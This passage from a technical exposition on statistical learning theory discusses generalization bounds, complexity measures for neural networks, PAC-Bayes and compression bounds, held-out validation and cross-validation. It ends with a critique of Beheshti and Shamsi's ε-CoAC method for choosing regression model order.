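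The proof compares two situations that lead to the same fits:

1. Draw a list of inputs whose length is proportional to n, and let all future inputs come from that list, with fresh noise in the target each time. If the list has length n, a sample of n contains about 37 percent of the list exactly once. At those inputs the fit returns a single noisy target, which adds σ² to the expected squared error. The excess risk is therefore at least about 0.37σ².
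2. If an input occurs several times in the sample, the fit depends only on the average of its targets. The same fits therefore arise, equally often, from a continuous distribution in which inputs never repeat and each target is an average of one or more noisy values. In this second situation, the excess risk tends to zero.

A bound that depends only on the fitted function must be large in the first situation, so it is also large in the second.

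Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, showed that a different kind of bound can still succeed. Ordinary uniform convergence also has to cover good functions that happen to fit the sample badly, whereas Koehler and colleagues consider only functions that fit it perfectly. For Gaussian inputs, they prove that every such function with weights of length at most B has

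**risk ≤ (1 + a small term) · B² · (average squared length of the inputs) / n**

For suitable covariances, a refined version of this bound recovers the condition for benign overfitting. This does not contradict Bartlett and Long's theorem, which concerns bounds that cannot use the training error. Their theorem also requires the bounds to hold for distributions on finite lists, which the Gaussian assumption excludes.

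In the running example with equal-variance features, we can put the average squared length of the minimum-norm weights into the formula and leave out the small term.

| Features p | Expected risk | Norm-based bound |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 12.2 | 13.6 |
| 200 | 2.68 | 3.35 |
| 1,000 | 2.31 | 2.45 |
| 10,000 | 2.33 | 2.34 |

The bound follows the second descent closely, with a slight error in the order of the last two rows. A person could compute it from the training data alone and use it to help choose among perfect fits after fitting them. But it does not apply to the model with four features, which has a risk of only 1.05, because no function in that class fits the data perfectly. The term that is supposed to be small is also not small at n = 100. With the constant that Koehler and colleagues prove, the theorem requires at least 13,000 examples at 95 percent confidence.

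### Complexity measures for neural networks

Neural networks have no exact formulas like these, so researchers test complexity measures by experiment. They train many networks, compute a measure for each and check whether it rises and falls with test error. Most of this evidence concerns classification, mainly of images, and may not carry over to regression with noisy targets.

The best-known comparison is *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang and colleagues, 2019), which examined more than a dozen bounds. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) reports that measures based on the size of the weights did rather poorly in such tests. Some of them moved in the opposite direction to the test error. Measures of sharpness, which describe how fast the training error rises when the weights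 change a little, did better.

None of the bounds was close to the true risk throughout, which led Gastpar and colleagues to their impossibility theorem for bounds that ignore the learning algorithm. Knowing the algorithm can help. If an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same function, its training error is an excellent estimate of its risk. But if an algorithm learns a suitable set of parity functions well, no estimate is reliably within 1/4 of its risk. Gastpar and colleagues recommend looking for bounds that fit particular combinations of algorithm and distribution.

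A measure could be far from the true risk and still rank networks correctly. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested this by changing one training setting at a time. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, which adds up products of weights along all routes through the network. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and went both down and up. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 barely changed the test error, but it raised the path norm above 100,000, and the norm then fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the training set grew.

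The trend can also reverse when the amount of data is fixed. In a set of 10,000 examples, Zhang and Louis replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones, which raises the test error. The path norm rose or fell depending on Adam's learning rate. They also prove that, for some networks, two training schedules produce identical predictions at every step, while measures based on weight size differ by orders of magnitude. Someone who used such a measure to choose between networks might only be comparing training settings.

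Other measures are more stable but don't reflect differences between data sets. One from the PAC-Bayes family, described below, gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and a third data set of much harder photographs.

Takeuchi's information criterion does better, but only under some conditions. It extends AIC by replacing the number of parameters with an effective number, which depends on the curvature of the training error and how much its slope varies from example to example. When Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 designs on four data sets, the criterion tracked the gap between training and validation error in networks that behave almost like linear models during training, but not in others. It also helped them decide which training runs to stop early.

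### Soft preferences instead of a choice of class

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this requires a new theory. On this view the mistake is to control complexity by restricting the class. A learner can use a very large class as long as it prefers simple functions and turns to complex ones only when the data demand it. Wilson's main example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty of the form

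γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …, with γ above 1

so that higher powers cost more. Wilson compared polynomials of degree 2, degree 15, and degree 15 with this kind of penalty on three regression problems of different complexity. The penalized polynomial did as well as or better than the others on every problem and at every sample size.

The running example supports this. Suppose she uses all 100 features at the original fixed inputs, with a penalty of 0.01 on the first squared weight, 0.04 on the second, 0.16 on the third and so on. At noise variance 1, the expected excess risk is 0.038, compared with 0.045 for the best class. The penalty can partly include the fifth and sixth features, whereas a class must include each feature fully or leave it out.

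But the factor of 4 matches the rate at which the squared coefficients fall, which she does not know. With a factor of 2 instead, the excess risk is 0.058, and with the same penalty on every weight it is at least 0.57. She now has to choose a penalty instead of a class. A wrong choice does less harm here, since doubling the penalty at each step is wrong but still gives a fairly good fit. She can also choose the penalty before seeing the data, if she has reason to think that the early features matter most.

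Wilson makes a related point about the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model with random weights would produce the training data. A standard textbook shows that it is highest for a polynomial of intermediate degree. Wilson attributes this to a prior that is the same for all coefficients, and argues that if the prior instead favoured lower powers, the marginal likelihood could be highest for an arbitrarily high degree.

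### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The soft preference also has a guarantee. Before seeing the data, give every function h in a countable class a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The union bound then shares the confidence budget δ in proportion to these weights, as structural risk minimization does with classes. A common choice gives more weight to functions with short descriptions. For a loss between 0 and 1, and a function that takes C bits to store, Wilson's version gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

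**risk ≤ training error + √( [C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) )**

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. A network with a million 32-bit parameters, trained on a million examples, has a penalty of 3.3 if stored in full, which makes the bound vacuous. If the network compresses to 80,000 bits, the penalty is 0.17. To compute the bound, the user trains the network by any method, compresses it, and measures the compressed network's file size and training error.

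PAC-Bayes bounds, which date back to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s, apply to a network with randomly drawn weights. The user fixes a distribution P over the weights before training, and training produces another distribution, Q. The penalty in the bound depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P. If predictions stay good when the weights change a little, Q can be broad, which usually brings it closer to P and saves bits compared with storing exact weights.

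Bounds of these kinds have been successful. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks, when most bounds for such models were vacuous. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues later did the same for language models, including LLaMA2, by compressing them, but their guarantees hold for the compressed network, not the original.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, get around this with a simpler substitute that has a good bound of its own. They measure how often the substitute and the original network disagree on new inputs, which don't need labels. If the substitute has a risk of at most 10 percent and the two disagree on at most 3 percent of all inputs, the original has a risk of at most 13 percent. The method certifies networks that are already trained, and it gave non-vacuous bounds for image classifiers and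 for the language model GPT-2 on product reviews.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports bounds for 30 image networks with up to 600 million parameters, without using compression or a substitute model. For one large network with a validation error of 0.2, the bound is 0.3. The method divides the possible inputs into regions and adds a penalty that depends on how many training examples fall into each. Bazinet and colleagues dispute the result and call the bounds vacuous.

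The theorem is also doubtful because it places no restriction on how the network depends on the training data. Suppose a function gives the correct label for every training input and a wrong label for every other input. With continuous inputs, its training error is 0 and its risk is 1. The penalty is the same for every function, so if the penalty is below 1, the bound is false for this one. The guarantee therefore cannot hold as stated unless the examples used to compute it were not used in training. Because the penalty is the same for every network, ranking networks by the bound would also be equivalent to ranking them by training error.

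Compression bounds do distinguish between models, but on small data sets they have the same problem as Vapnik's bounds. Suppose the person with 100 points stores each coefficient in 8 bits. At 95 percent confidence, the penalty is 0.25 for one feature and 0.40 for four, neither of which is vacuous. On the same scale, with squared loss capped at 64, going from one feature to four lowers the expected training error by only 0.006, so the bound still ranks one feature ahead of four.

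Zhang and Louis give the strongest case for a bound that could guide a choice before training. The bound uses the marginal likelihood of the network's design, so it needs the data and the design but no trained network. In their experiments it was close to the test error, ranked the three image data sets correctly by difficulty and rose with the error as labels became less reliable. It does not depend on the training method, which makes it stable but means it cannot reflect any benefit from better training. They calculate it by treating the network as a Gaussian process, an approximation that leaves out how networks learn new features from data. They tested it on classification, so their results do not show how well it would rank regression models fitted to 100 noisy targets.

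## Choosing by held-out data, and a proposed alternative

PAC reasoning does support one way of choosing a model's complexity, which is to compare fitted candidates on data not used to fit them. The earlier bounds had to cover every function in a class because the learner picks its function using the same data used to measure its error. With held-out data, a bound only has to cover the fitted candidates.

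### The guarantee for held-out data

Suppose a person fits K candidates, such as polynomials of 20 different degrees, and keeps v points out of the fitting. The candidates do not depend on those v points, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to them as they would to K functions chosen in advance. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every held-out error is within

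**t = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2v) )**

of the corresponding risk. For δ = 0.05 this gives the following limits.

| Candidates K | v = 200 | v = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| 2,000 | 0.17 | 0.075 |

The formula doesn't depend on the dimension of a class or the number of parameters, so a candidate can be a straight line, a network with a billion weights or a function from a class that is not PAC learnable. Vapnik's bound, by comparison, is 0.40 for 1,000 examples and a class of dimension 5.

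The person then selects the candidate with the smallest held-out error. The uniform convergence argument still applies, with held-out error in place of training error, so the selected model's risk exceeds the best candidate's by at most 2t. This is the agnostic PAC guarantee for a finite class. With 20 candidates and 1,000 held-out points, 2t is 0.12. Seldin describes validation as learning from a reduced class that contains only the fitted candidates.

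The guarantee is still loose for squared loss with few points. If the person with 100 points holds out 20 to compare ten candidates, t is 0.39. With the squared loss capped at 64, this is about 25 in the original units, compared with a noise floor of 1.

Held-out data help her more than this suggests, because she only needs to compare the candidates. The average of 20 squared noise terms has a standard deviation of 0.32 in the running example, but it moves all the candidates' held-out errors up or down together. The held-out error with one feature exceeds the error with four by 0.29 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.27 if we ignore which inputs she holds out. She would prefer four features to one about six times in seven. She would prefer four to ten only about 70 percent of the time, but wrongly choosing ten would increase her prediction error less than wrongly choosing one.

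### The price in training data

Holding out points leaves fewer for fitting the model. With 80 points instead of 100, the expected estimation error for four features rises from 0.04 to 0.05. The best complexity can also change, since a feature is worth including only if its squared coefficient exceeds σ²/n. Four features are still best with 80 points, but three are best with 50.

Seldin considers the two extremes of splitting the data. If only one point is held out and the loss is yes/no, the held-out error can only be 0 or 1, which gives very little information about the risk. At the other extreme, the model is trained on a single point, and the held-out error accurately estimates the risk of a useless model. Many people split the data somewhere in between, select a complexity and then refit the chosen model to all the data. Refitting usually improves the predictions, but the guarantee covers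 only the function fitted to the smaller set.

### What cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation uses every point for both fitting and evaluation. The k-fold version splits the data into k equal parts, called folds, and holds out each in turn while fitting every candidate to the rest. The analyst then selects the candidate with the lowest average error on the held-out folds and refits it to all the data.

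In the running example, a model with four features would have a lower tenfold cross-validation error than a model with one about 99 percent of the time, and a lower error than a model with ten nearly 90 percent of the time. This rough calculation assumes that errors in different folds are independent, which is not quite true.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for least squares the cross-validation score is better understood as an estimate of the average risk over many training sets of the same kind than as an estimate of the refitted model's risk. They assume a linear model that contains the true function, with Gaussian noise of constant variance. Under these assumptions, the score is statistically independent of the fitted model's actual risk for given inputs.

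The proof has two steps:

1. Adding any linear function of the inputs to the targets shifts all the least-squares fits by the same function. The prediction errors in every fold stay the same, so the score depends only on the residuals of the full fit.
2. The risk of the full fit depends only on its estimated coefficients. In the Gaussian linear model, these are independent of the residuals.

With 100 points, four features and noise variance 1, for example, the estimation error at fixed inputs averages 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.028 between data sets. If the four features can represent the true function exactly, the cross-validation score gives no information about whether this fit is better or worse than average. Bates and colleagues find the same for data splitting, the bootstrap and Mallows's Cp, which is related to AIC.

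This does little harm when choosing a complexity. The expected excess risk for each number of features is an average over training sets, so cross-validation estimates roughly the quantity she wants to compare. It matters more when someone reports the score as the error of one particular model.

The usual confidence intervals around the score are also too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 examples and 1,000 features, of which only four mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10 percent of the time missed it 31 percent of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended level. The standard formula treats the n errors as independent, although each point helps train the models that predict the others. Bates and colleagues propose a nested form of cross-validation that estimates the variance better, and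 its intervals had about the right coverage in many of their examples.

### Why the theory is harder than for one split

Seldin calls standard cross-validation a fairly robust heuristic that lacks theoretical guarantees and can fail on specially constructed examples. In one such example, the labels are fair coin flips, and the learner always predicts 1 if its training set contains an odd number of 1s, and always 0 otherwise. When one example is left out at a time, the learner predicts every left-out label correctly if the full sample contains an even number of 1s, and incorrectly if the number is odd. The cross-validation error is therefore 0 or 1, although the true error rate is always 1/2.

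Each prediction in this example is a fair test of the function that made it. Averaging the errors does not help because they all rise and fall together. The learner is also extremely unstable, since changing one label reverses all its predictions.

Xu, Hong and Fisher (2017), in *(β, ϖ)-stability for cross-validation and the choice of the number of folds*, point out that repeated splitting adds sampling error and can make the errors in successive rounds correlated. They therefore study how far training and test errors can differ across the rounds. Their bounds cover independent data and some kinds of dependent data. But the bounds add a penalty for the Rademacher complexity of the class to the training error, so they again depend on class complexity, which a single split had removed.

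A cruder guarantee avoids this. With K candidates and k folds there are Kk fitted functions, and each has its own n/k held-out points. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these held-out errors is within

√( ln(2Kk/δ) / (2n/k) )

of the risk. The average over the folds is then equally close to the average risk of the k fits. For 20 candidates, ten folds and 1,000 points the limit is 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.18 for a single split with 100 held-out points. The argument gives no credit for averaging over folds, and it doesn't cover a model refitted to all the data.

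If the loss is squared error, it does cover a model that averages the predictions of the k fits, because that model's risk is at most the average risk of the k fits.

### When held-out data mislead

Held-out data can mislead when the sample is small, as the comparison between four features and ten showed, and also when there are many candidates. Suppose 20 classifiers all have a true error rate of 0.2 and make independent mistakes on 200 held-out points. The lowest of their held-out error rates will be about 0.15 on average. With 2,000 such classifiers, it will be about 0.11. Choosing the classifier with the lowest rate does no harm here because all of them are equally good, but that rate is far below the classifier's true error rate. If some candidates are worse than others, a poor one can also be chosen by luck, as with the archers.

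An unbiased estimate of the selected model's risk requires a third set of points that had no influence on the choice. Seldin warns that calling some points a test set does not make them one. If a person tests a nearest-neighbour method, dislikes the result, tries a neural network and keeps it because it does better on the same test set, she has used that set for selection, and the network's error on it is no longer an unbiased estimate of its risk.

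Dependence between examples can do more damage, because more data may not reduce that damage. Suppose each patient in a drug trial provides two nearly identical readings, and the patients' responses vary with variance 1 but are unrelated to the recorded inputs. One candidate predicts the overall mean. The other copies the target of the reading with the most similar inputs. If the person leaves out one reading at a time, the second candidate copies the same patient's other reading, so its error is close to 0, while the mean has an error of about 1. On new patients, the mean still has an error of about 1, but copying has an error of 2.

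She can prevent this by keeping both readings from a patient in the same fold. A random split relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. *Are you sure?* (Reuter and de Franca, 2026), a survey of methods that search for formulas to fit data, names grouped data and time series as cases where exchangeability can fail. For data collected over time, such as product reviews, Seldin suggests training on the earlier examples and validating on the later ones to get an idea of how much the source changes.

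No split of the old data can show how well a model will predict on a source that differs in some new way. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and applied to Twitter. In regression, two curves may make the same predictions at every dose in a trial but diverge at higher doses. Cross-validation would score them equally, although one might be much less accurate for patients who receive those higher doses.

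### How people set complexity for tabular data

Current practice with tabular data relies heavily on cross-validation. TabArena, a continuously updated benchmark, is a good record of that practice. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues launched it in *TabArena* (2025) with 16 types of model and 51 data sets. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) counts 13 regression tasks among the data sets, which are scored by root mean squared error.

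Most of the models have several settings that affect complexity, such as the depth and number of decision trees. For each tunable model, Erickson and colleagues try the default settings and 200 random combinations, and choose the one with the best score in eightfold cross-validation. They then use an outer round of cross-validation to measure the error on data not used to choose the settings. They repeat the outer round more often for small data sets, where chance affects the measured error more.

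For most models, the final predictor averages the eight fits from the folds rather than being refit to all the data, so the crude guarantee above applies if the loss is bounded. With 8,000 training rows and 201 combinations of settings, the guarantee puts the cross-validation score within 0.074 of the average risk of the eight fits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Individual models generally gave their best results when the user took a weighted average of several versions with different settings, rather than settling on one complexity. The weights are also chosen from the data, and the crude guarantee does not cover that choice. With tuning and this kind of averaging, the best neural networks matched or beat boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees and had long been the usual favourite.

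Pretrained models such as TabPFN change the choice more radically. The developers train a network on many artificial data sets. The user then gives it her training examples and the new inputs, and it returns predictions without adjusting its weights. Most of its preferences for some patterns over others are therefore set before she has any data, and they resemble the soft preferences that Wilson recommends.

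In the 2025 results, pretrained models did best on small data sets, even without tuning. The version tested, TabPFNv2, accepted at most 10,000 training examples and 500 features. A person can compare such a model with her own regressions on held-out data, and it counts as one candidate however many weights it has. The held-out examples must not have been in its pretraining data.

These results don't settle what the person with 100 points should do, because TabArena leaves out data sets with fewer than 500 training examples. It also leaves out grouped or time-ordered data.

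### Beheshti and Shamsi's alternative

Beheshti and Shamsi want to choose a model's complexity without holding out data. They propose ε-Confidence Approximately Correct (ε-CoAC) learning in response to the shortcomings they see in PAC learning for regression. It applies to least squares with Gaussian noise at fixed inputs, as in the running example.

The quantity of interest is the noise-free error, which is the mean squared distance between the fitted values and the true function at the inputs. In the running example this is the excess risk. A fit is ε-CoAC learnable if

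**(noise-free error) / (2σ²) < ε**

The left side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence per example between the distributions of targets under the true function and the fitted one. It therefore measures accuracy relative to the noise, whereas the ε in a PAC guarantee is an amount of risk.

Suppose first that the class is known to contain the true function. The noise-free error is then σ²/n times a chi-square variable with m degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of m squared standard Gaussian variables. It has mean σ²m/n and standard deviation σ²√(2m)/n. Allowing β standard deviations above the mean, Beheshti and Shamsi obtain the requirement

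**n ≥ (m + β√(2m)) / (2ε)**

The noise variance cancels because the definition divides by it.

If the true order is unknown, the noise-free error also includes the approximation error. Nobody can observe either of them, but the training error T contains the approximation error too. The method therefore works as follows for each m:

1. Compute T. Its expected value is the approximation error plus σ²(1 − m/n).
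2. Find the largest approximation error for which the observed T would lie within α standard deviations of its expected value.
3. Add the expected estimation error, σ²m/n, and β standard deviations, to get an upper bound on the noise-free error.

The bound has the form

**T − σ²(1 − m/n) + σ²m/n + βσ²√(2m)/n + a margin that depends on α**

The person chooses the m with the smallest bound. If that is the largest m on her list, Beheshti and Shamsi advise extending the list until the bound starts to rise.

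### The sample sizes in the simulation

Beheshti and Shamsi tested the method on a polynomial with five terms, from x to x⁵, and inputs between 0 and 10. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The table shows how many examples were needed for different values of ε.

| ε | True requirement | Bound, order known | Bound, order unknown, σ² = 0.2 | Bound, order unknown, σ² = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
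| 0.10 | 24 | 43 | 62 | 89 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 81 | 116 | 191 |
| 0.02 | 131 | 202 | 270 | 304 |

The true requirement uses the actual noise-free error, which is known only in a simulation. For ε = 0.05, the theory agrees with it. The expected noise-free error is 5σ²/n, and dividing by 2σ² gives 5/(2n), which equals 0.05 at n = 50. Without the factor of 2, n would be 100. One of the paper's later formulas omits this factor, which doubles the bound for every m and so does not affect the choice of order.

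These sample sizes are far smaller than those from Vapnik's formula, partly because the method assumes much more. It requires the form of the noise to be known and covers only fixed inputs.

The stated confidence levels are less reliable. Beheshti and Shamsi give 95.45 percent for the 81 examples, which is the probability that a Gaussian variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean. That corresponds to β = 2, but their formula gives 81 examples for β = 1 and 114 for β = 2. The chi-square distribution shows that 81 examples are enough in about 85 percent of data sets, and that 95 percent confidence requires 111. Chebyshev's inequality, which they use in the derivation, guarantees only 75 percent confidence for β = 2 and gives no guarantee for β = 1.

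The margin for an unknown order has a larger problem. Its main term should shrink like 1/√n, as the standard deviation of the training error does, but in the published formula it shrinks like 1/n. With 100 points, four features, noise variance 1 and α = 2, the whole margin should be about 0.37, but the formula gives 0.11. The table's figure of 116 examples matches the published formula with α = β = 1, whereas the corrected margin gives about 370.

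The formula also does not explain why doubling the noise variance raises the requirement from 116 to 191. For the five-term class, the training error divided by σ² has the same distribution at both noise levels, and the bound is also the same. Taking the smallest bound over several orders can only reduce the requirement.

### The comparison with cross-validation

Beheshti and Shamsi also compared ε-CoAC with fivefold cross-validation. With 50 examples, the average order ε-CoAC chose was much closer to the true order of 5 than the average cross-validation chose.

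| Noise variance | Order, ε-CoAC | Order, cross-validation | Mean squared error, ε-CoAC | Mean squared error, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.98 | 3.10 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 5.03 | 3.55 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 5.07 | 4.55 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Beheshti and Shamsi attribute the difference to the data that cross-validation holds out from each fit. This is plausible with 50 examples, where each fit uses only 40. But finding the true order does not necessarily mean predicting well.

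The reported errors would settle this, but they are hard to interpret. The paper's signal-to-noise ratios imply that the true function has a mean square of about 0.5, so predicting 0 everywhere would give a noise-free error of about 0.5. Both methods have larger errors than that in the first two rows. A five-term fit at noise variance 0.9 should have an error of about 0.09. So the errors in the table appear to measure something other than the noise-free error that the theory bounds.

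With 100 examples at noise variance 0.5, the reported errors are 0.119 for ε-CoAC and 0.265 for cross-validation. The choice of order cannot explain this gap, because Beheshti and Shamsi say that both methods consistently chose order 5 at this sample size. If both then fit five terms to all the data, they produce the same function. Even if the cross-validated model was fit to only 80 of the examples, its expected error would be just a quarter higher.

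ε-CoAC was also much faster, taking about one second where cross-validation took over five minutes. Fivefold cross-validation needs only about five times as many fits, so most of this difference must come from how the two were programmed. For least squares there is even a version that needs no extra fits. The error at a left-out point equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 minus its leverage, a number that measures how strongly the point pulls the curve towards itself.

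### How the penalty compares with AIC

If α and β are both zero, the ε-CoAC bound becomes

T + 2σ²m/n − σ²

This is AIC for a known noise variance, apart from σ², which is the same for every m. ε-CoAC therefore adds a safety margin to AIC. The β term raises the penalty for each additional feature, but by less as m grows. With β = 3, as in the comparison with cross-validation, the fifth feature adds about 3σ²/n to the penalty and the fiftieth about 2.3σ²/n. AIC adds 2σ²/n for every feature, and BIC adds 4.6σ²/n at n = 100.

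We can apply the published formula to the expected training errors in the running example, with α = β = 3 and the true noise variance. It selects two features at noise variance 4, three at 1 and six at 0.04. The best numbers are three, four and six, and AIC selects them. ε-CoAC also selects them with the corrected margin, though only narrowly at the highest noise level. The corrected margin falls slightly as the fit improves, which offsets much of the added penalty for another feature.

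ε-CoAC also needs the noise variance. For a class that contains the true function, Beheshti and Shamsi derive a range of plausible values from the training error. With 100 points, four features, a training error of 0.96 and α = 2, the range is 0.78 to 1.41. Four features are the best choice throughout that range, so the uncertainty would do no harm here. But the range is circular in the same way as the usual estimate, because it assumes that the class is already rich enough. Reuter and de Franca note that the noise variance can also differ from one input to another, in which case a single σ² is wrong for most of the data.

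The evidence for ε-CoAC comes from one polynomial with Gaussian noise, and the list of candidates included the true order. Choosing by held-out data also works for decision trees, neural networks and noise of unknown shape, where the chi-square calculation does not apply. The ε-CoAC bound does not yet give a guarantee for the order it selects. Chebyshev's inequality with β = 3 leaves up to an 11 percent chance of failure for each order, so with ten orders the union bound on the chance of any failure exceeds 100 percent.
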